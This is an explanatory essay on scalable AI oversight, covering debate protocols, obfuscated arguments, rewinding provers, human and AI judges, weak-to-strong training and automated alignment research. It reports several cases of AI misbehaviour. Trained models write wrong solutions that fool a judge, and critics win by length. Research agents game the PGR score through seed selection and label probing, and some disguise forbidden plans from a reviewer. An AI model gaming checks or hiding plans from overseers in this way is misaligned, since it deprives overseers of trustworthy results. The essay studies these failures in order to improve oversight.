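*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that limit the honest side's work. Alice writes out her reasoning in full, Bob names a step he disputes, and a person judges a small part of the reasoning. For any problem that takes a polynomial number of steps, the honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. If an AI system drafts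 a legal contract, a rater would read a fixed number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the same saving as the minimum number of bits of the debate that a verifier must read to decide correctly.

Debate needs both debaters. In an ordinary interactive proof, a verifier questions a single powerful prover. Such proofs also reach PSPACE, but only for tasks with an exact mathematical definition. This result fails when the task depends on a source that the verifier can consult but not look inside, such as a person's judgement of whether a clause is fair. Debate still works because the opponent points the verifier to the right question.

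The protocol requires Alice to break her whole argument into steps that a person could judge. For a change to a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Leike imagines a system that predicts the effects of drugs but cannot explain its predictions. Such a system could not provide this kind of argument.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Alice expanded only the part of her argument that Bob disputed. This saves a great deal of work, but it lets a dishonest debater use what Beth Barnes described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that both sides know is there but neither can locate.

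*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too much computing. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. He has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in a thousand, and hundreds of rounds remain. Alice almost always wins, even though Bob knows her claim is false.

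A program could be wrong in the same way if tests showed that it fails somewhere but nobody could find the faulty line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the honest side can then do no better than guess. Obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is safe, gives obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate could end differently from a check of the whole argument.

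### Betting on probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she bet in the right direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

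Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is at most one point off. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate, and Bob can still say that the whole claim is false.

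Bob can defeat an honest argument in the same way, by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend on small changes in those probabilities, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100, because if each is wrong 1 percent of the time and no two errors coincide, the conclusion is always wrong.

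The size of ρ matters because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument splits. With two splits, that is 1/64 for the drug studies but one in a million for the argument with 100 essential parts. Mathematical proofs and security reviews usually resemble the second example. Alice also has to know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. If she has no stable way to split a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

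Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest estimator's effort as comparable to a dishonest prover's, but in their bound it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, although a trained model might do better than the construction in the proof. The 2025 version also defined stability incorrectly, and three people who are now coauthors found and fixed the error for the July 2026 version.

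### Doing without an honest debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They return to a single untrusted prover. No such protocol can work for every task that relies on human judgement, since the result may depend on every judgement, and the verifier would then have to repeat them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the tasks.

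Their main restriction is that the computation must be robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the judgements it relies on would not change its result. Suppose 650 of 1,000 raters approved an answer and the prover claims that a majority rejected it. The prover then has to misreport at least 150 of the 1,000 ratings. A verifier who checks with 19 randomly chosen raters has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false report. With a million raters and the same proportions, 19 would still be enough.

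Legal contracts, which Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work, are not robust in this sense if one bad clause spoils the whole contract. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by taking the majority answer from several people, but that doesn't help here. If nine people judge each of 1,000 clauses and one clause is bad, the prover can hide it by misreporting five of the 9,000 judgements. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the five, the verifier has to recheck about 4,000 judgements, which is more work than having one person read every clause.

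Chen and colleagues also cover tasks that consult a source encoded as a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be encoded this way, and the verifier then needs to query it only once, but nobody knows how to encode a person's judgement this way.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make such proofs more efficient by letting the verifier rewind the model, which developers can do with an AI but nobody can do with a person. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question, so the model's second answer cannot depend on the first question.

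The verifier uses rewinding to keep the prover's answers consistent. The prover first works out a long record of the computation, including every judgement it claims a person or database gave, and the verifier asks to see only a few entries. A dishonest prover that remembered earlier questions could invent entries to fit them. If the verifier rewinds the prover to the same saved state before each request, its answers are as fixed as if it had written down the whole record in advance. The verifier then compares a random sample of the claimed judgements with the real ones. If the computation is robust, a false result requires many false entries, so a small sample will almost certainly contain one.

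Guan and colleagues tested the method using the digit-recognising program from the 2018 debate paper as the source of judgements. Each computation ran the program on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether a majority of its answers favoured a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2^26). The verifier consulted the program a median of about 76 times however many views there were, and would accept a false result less than once in a trillion attempts. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

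Guan and colleagues point out that the test was easy, because a verifier who only wants to know the majority answer could sample about 76 views without a prover. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the test included neither. They also used only images for which the computation was fairly robust.

The guarantee fails if the prover has memory that the verifier does not rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file, send a message or call a web service could record the first question and read that record after the verifier restores its state. It could then make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. To prevent this, the verifier would have to run the agent in a sealed virtual machine and restore its files along with the model.

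### Verifiers who make mistakes

These protocols mostly treat a human judgement as the correct answer to a small question. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for human mistakes in some checks. In its protocol, a person questions a language model about a claim, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

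Suppose each check exposes a false claim half of the time, and the person misreads the result of a check 2 percent of the time. With five checks, she accepts about 3 percent of false claims and 90 percent of true ones. With ten, she accepts only 0.1 percent of false claims, but also only 82 percent of true ones. Each additional check makes her less likely to accept a false claim, but it also gives a true one another chance to fail. If her time is fixed, more checks leave less time for each, and she will make more mistakes.

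Zhang and colleagues show that small checks can still be better than one large one if splitting the work makes each check easy enough. They assume the difficulty of the checks in their examples instead of measuring it, and in their simulations a second language model stands in for the person. Somebody also has to know how often a check would expose a false claim. Nobody knows this figure for an argument that an AI system is safe, but it is easy to work out for a conference schedule with 50 requirements. If the schedule breaks any of them, checking one at random has at least a 2 percent chance of finding a conflict.

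### Debates in front of AI judges

Most experiments use short exchanges in ordinary language instead of these recursive protocols, so they test whether a judge can weigh arguments. Early experiments used questions about a long text. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could see the text and the judge could not. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested judges who had the same information as the debaters and found smaller and less consistent gains. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

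Two later studies explain some of the difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic of equal strength agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge it. The critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference, and the judges checked much less once it had spoken and just summarised its opinion.

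Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition agrees with the theory, which requires a judge who settles the disputed step. Elasky and colleagues also found that leaving out the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided almost all of the benefit of debate in their tests.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method. A Google model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged its solutions. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In one version of the training, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique by the model being trained, which earned a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

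Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed roughly steady for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

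The critics learned to fool the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, their critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room for a good explanation. Until the researchers changed the rules, refuting a lie was harder than telling one in this game. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to a fooled judge unless developers restrict the players.

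### Debates in front of people

AI judges may be poor substitutes for human judges. The 2025 Google DeepMind report warns that a weak model may not be able to follow the arguments at all, and that the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent after they heard from a single consultant.

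In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People picked the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. Consultancy did not help. The improvement is larger than chance would explain, but the starting point was low because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The 57.6 percent matches 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time.

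Weaker AI judges in the same study chose correctly about 85 percent of the time without debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop could be due to chance.

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or put a favourable point first, without changing the evidence. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges,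 so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a system to win debates would favour whichever arguments sway the judge.

Several judges could vote. With weighted voting, the accuracy of groups in Carro and colleagues' study rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Suppose each judge is right 57.6 percent of the time, as people were after the debates about science. A majority of seven independent judges would then be right 66 percent of the time. But if the dishonest side's rhetoric lowers every judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 49 percent, the majority would be right only 48 percent of the time, and adding more judges would make it less accurate.

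## What weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research need

Critiques and debates are meant to improve human judgements, whereas weak-to-strong training accepts faulty judgements and relies on the stronger model to perform better than the supervisor that gave them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed this training as a way to study how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves. No such systems were available to test, so a small model stood in for the human supervisors.

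### Learning from a weaker teacher

The researchers first train a small model on correct answers to some task. This weak supervisor then labels new examples, making mistakes as it goes, and a much larger model, the student, trains on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers, which shows the best the student could have done. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

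PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct answers. Suppose the task is to say whether a code change contains a bug. If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, the student 80 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0.

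Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In the widest pairing they recovered only about a quarter, but this rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. Students did much worse on the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, where they usually recovered about 10 percent.

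The usual explanation is that the large model already knows a lot about the task from its earlier training on text, and the labels mostly indicate which of its abilities to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* addresses how a student that is right 60 percent of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70 percent of the time and end up at 75 percent. It proposes that the two know different things. Suppose the student adopts the teacher's answers on 100 questions except where it is sure of its own. If it overrules the teacher 11 times, correcting 8 mistakes and introducing 3, it ends with 70 + 8 − 3 = 75 right answers.

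### Errors that the student does not copy

Most oversight proposals rely on some version of the premise that judging is easier than doing. Burns and colleagues point out that their proposal, weak-to-strong training, does not. The capability version requires the supervisor's labels to be accurate enough for the final purpose, but in weak-to-strong training only the student has to be that accurate. The labels also don't have to take less effort than the work itself, provided that people can produce enough of them, or be more reliable than the supervisor's own attempts. They do have to carry some information about the right answer.

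The student must also not learn the supervisor's mistakes. In the code example, the supervisor mislabels 30 changes in 100. If those mistakes are scattered at random, the student cannot easily predict them and will tend to learn what the correct labels have in common. If the supervisor calls every long change buggy, the student can easily learn that rule, and with enough training it will reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly and score a PGR of 0.

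Burns and colleagues found that students often copied their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on only 70 percent of examples, but the students in the study often agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers.

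The checking problem comes back because calculating PGR requires correct answers, both to score the supervisor and the student and to train a third model for comparison. Researchers have these answers because they pick tasks that people can already do. A developer who trains a system on human judgements of work that nobody can assess could not tell whether it had learned what people meant or what they would say. It is encouraging that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors in the 2023 experiments, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors, because future models will be trained on vast amounts of human writing and will be very good at predicting human mistakes.

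Follow-up work on the training method brought modest gains. Researchers at EleutherAI repeated the experiments with open models and tried several changes, but only the reward for confidence showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more weight to the labels that the weak model is surer of. On questions from four online forums, the trained models' answers beat those of an untreated baseline 56.6 percent of the time with this weighting and 55.8 percent without it. A preference model decided which answers won, so even this small gain depends on how reliable that model's judgments are.

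### Agents that do the research

In 2026, AI agents made much faster progress on the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine Claude agents at Anthropic that proposed training methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, with a very small model supervising one about eight times its size. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

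The score overstates what the agents found, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time. They raised their scores with tricks that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose or fell. On a mathematics task, the agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they did not need the weak supervisor.

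The team tested two of the methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The best method did well on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they drew out the large model's knowledge badly and think other ways of questioning it might work better.

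The team reports spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. This is first-hand evidence for the cost version in alignment research, but the team relied on the PGR score for much of the verification. Without correct labels to compute that score, the researchers would have had to judge whether a method worked from its description alone. They also expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce methods that people find hard to verify.

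In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each kind had three to five public benchmarks that the agents could optimise and one that they never saw. The best-scoring methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

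The comparison with people was less even. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average to do so. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine those methods.

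The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At an hour each, one person would need 40 working weeks to read them. Chen and colleagues therefore had an AI monitor approve the code before each run, and AI systems search the records for cheating afterwards. These systems confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The same model powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so the count leaves out any trick the model does not recognise as cheating.

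Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to how developers might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using only new training data. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in another. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one on faults that an audit can find. They do not claim that this extends to faults without a benchmark, or to research that is hard to supervise.

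### People as reviewers of AI research

These experiments are early steps in a plan that OpenAI announced in 2023. AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as an attempt to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years, by first building a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that this is easier than solving everything directly, because the system need not be fully aligned or know much about the world outside its field, and people can discard any of its work that they cannot evaluate rigorously.

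Unlike weak-to-strong training, this plan needs all three versions of the premise. The cost version has to hold because a few hundred people would review the output of thousands of agents, so each review has to be short in absolute terms as well as shorter than the research. The reliability version has to hold for questions that experiments can't answer quickly. The capability version matters little while the agents work at the level of their reviewers, but a great deal once they do better research than people can.

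In the discussion of an earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike separated a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim, which he thought unlikely, is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. The weak claim, about which he was fairly optimistic, is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

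He added that accepting bad proposals matters much more than rejecting good ones, since the agents can always produce more. Suppose one proposal in 100 is sound, and reviewers accept a fifth of the sound ones and one in 1,000 of the unsound ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, they accept 200 sound ones and 99 unsound ones. Ten times as many proposals would yield 2,000 sound ones, but about a third of the accepted proposals would still be unsound.

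### Would a human solution persuade anyone?

Leike's main argument for relying on human evaluation is that without it, people could not recognise a solution found by humans either, so each AI developer would have to find its own. People could trust researchers with a good record on other problems, but Leike thought that a good record on problems people can check might not carry over to one they cannot.

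A participant in the discussion replied that people may be better at judging other people's proposals than those of a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest score. Leike called this a fair point. Reviewers rely on a colleague's mistakes being honest, but training a model for approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. People might therefore be able to evaluate human research well enough for science to work, but not AI research on the same subject.

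Another participant illustrated the difference with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 short texts look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct, a system that picks at random among the promising ones will almost certainly pick a wrong one. With a longer review, fewer texts would look promising, but by this argument they would still far outnumber the correct ones. People do better because they are trying to find the truth and not only to please the reviewer, so the AI system would have to try to find the truth too.

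However, counting texts does not show how hard each kind is to find, and the same count applies to a human author. Christiano, arguing with Wentworth in the same discussion, expected fooling the reviewer to be easier than doing good work when the review is short, and harder when well-informed critics have time to look for holes. If he is right, the plan depends on how many hours of review each proposal gets, and a large volume of AI research would tend to reduce those hours.

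One way around the objection is to train the system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for high ratings. Its mistakes would then resemble the ones reviewers already know. It would be unlikely to do much better than the people it imitates, but it could still speed up research considerably.

A different objection is that bad proposals may persuade people too easily. Many arguments in philosophy and cryptography have convinced experts and later turned out to have holes. The participant who raised this objection guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a secure cipher. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. What people learned about recognising secure ciphers also helped them judge every later cipher, so the effort counts against the cost version only for the first few, but alignment research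 is still at that early stage.

### Measurable and unmeasurable research

How well people can evaluate alignment research depends on the kind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods, such as measuring whether a new training method makes a model lie less on a hidden test. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research. An example is the argument that a collection of such tests, all run on weaker models, is enough to show that the next model will not deceive anyone when it has the chance to do serious harm. Carlsmith proposes automating the first kind on a large scale and using the results to help automate the second.

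Chen and colleagues' work suggests that the first step is feasible. The second is untested, and the two kinds are hard to separate. Bowkis and colleagues note that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous record. An AI agent may also make mistakes that no person would. In their example, an agent saves a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden aim, in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can read the name.

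They add that a conclusion can be wrong even when every study behind it is right. Suppose reviewers initially give a new model a 50 percent chance of scheming. Ten studies come back favourable, a result each would give 90 percent of the time for a safe model and 50 percent of the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.3 percent. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and would succeed or fail together, they count as a single study, and the chance falls only to 36 percent. Agents that share their training are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who checks the studies one at a time will not see that they depend on the same one.

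In ordinary science, later work would correct such a mistake, but here the correction might come only after developers had deployed a dangerous system. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes a related point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025). People can fix the faults of current models because they can read a record of what a model did and see whether it misbehaved, but they lose that source of correct answers once a model does things too complicated for them to follow. Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned and that this hard part has not started yet.

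He calls handing the hard parts to an automated researcher "a very good plan", but he thinks people will still have to work on them. The change will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. Someone also has to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on them would have little idea what to ask the system to do or how well it was doing, and a race between developers might leave too little time to find out.

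Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He grants that alignment research as a whole is hard and lacks clear criteria, but argues that researchers have made many parts of it measurable, including weak-to-strong training with PGR and the behaviour of released models with automated audits. Where a result is hard to judge, he suggests having the models replicate it many times. This helps with chance errors, but copies of one model may all make the same reasoning mistake.

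He also argues that people will be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. If he is right, developers can build that system even if the capability version is false, as long as the cost and reliability versions hold. They would then need to trust it with later systems whose research they cannot follow. Leike's aim is a system that people trust to do this better than they could, so the last thing people must judge correctly is whether it deserves that trust.

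PGR cannot settle that question, because it needs correct answers. Hubinger suggests that reviewers, human or AI, practise on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. Testing reviewers on these models gives true positive and true negative rates for planted faults, much as planted bugs did for CriticGPT. How far those rates apply to a fault that arose by itself, in a more capable model with a reason to hide it, is again a conceptual question.
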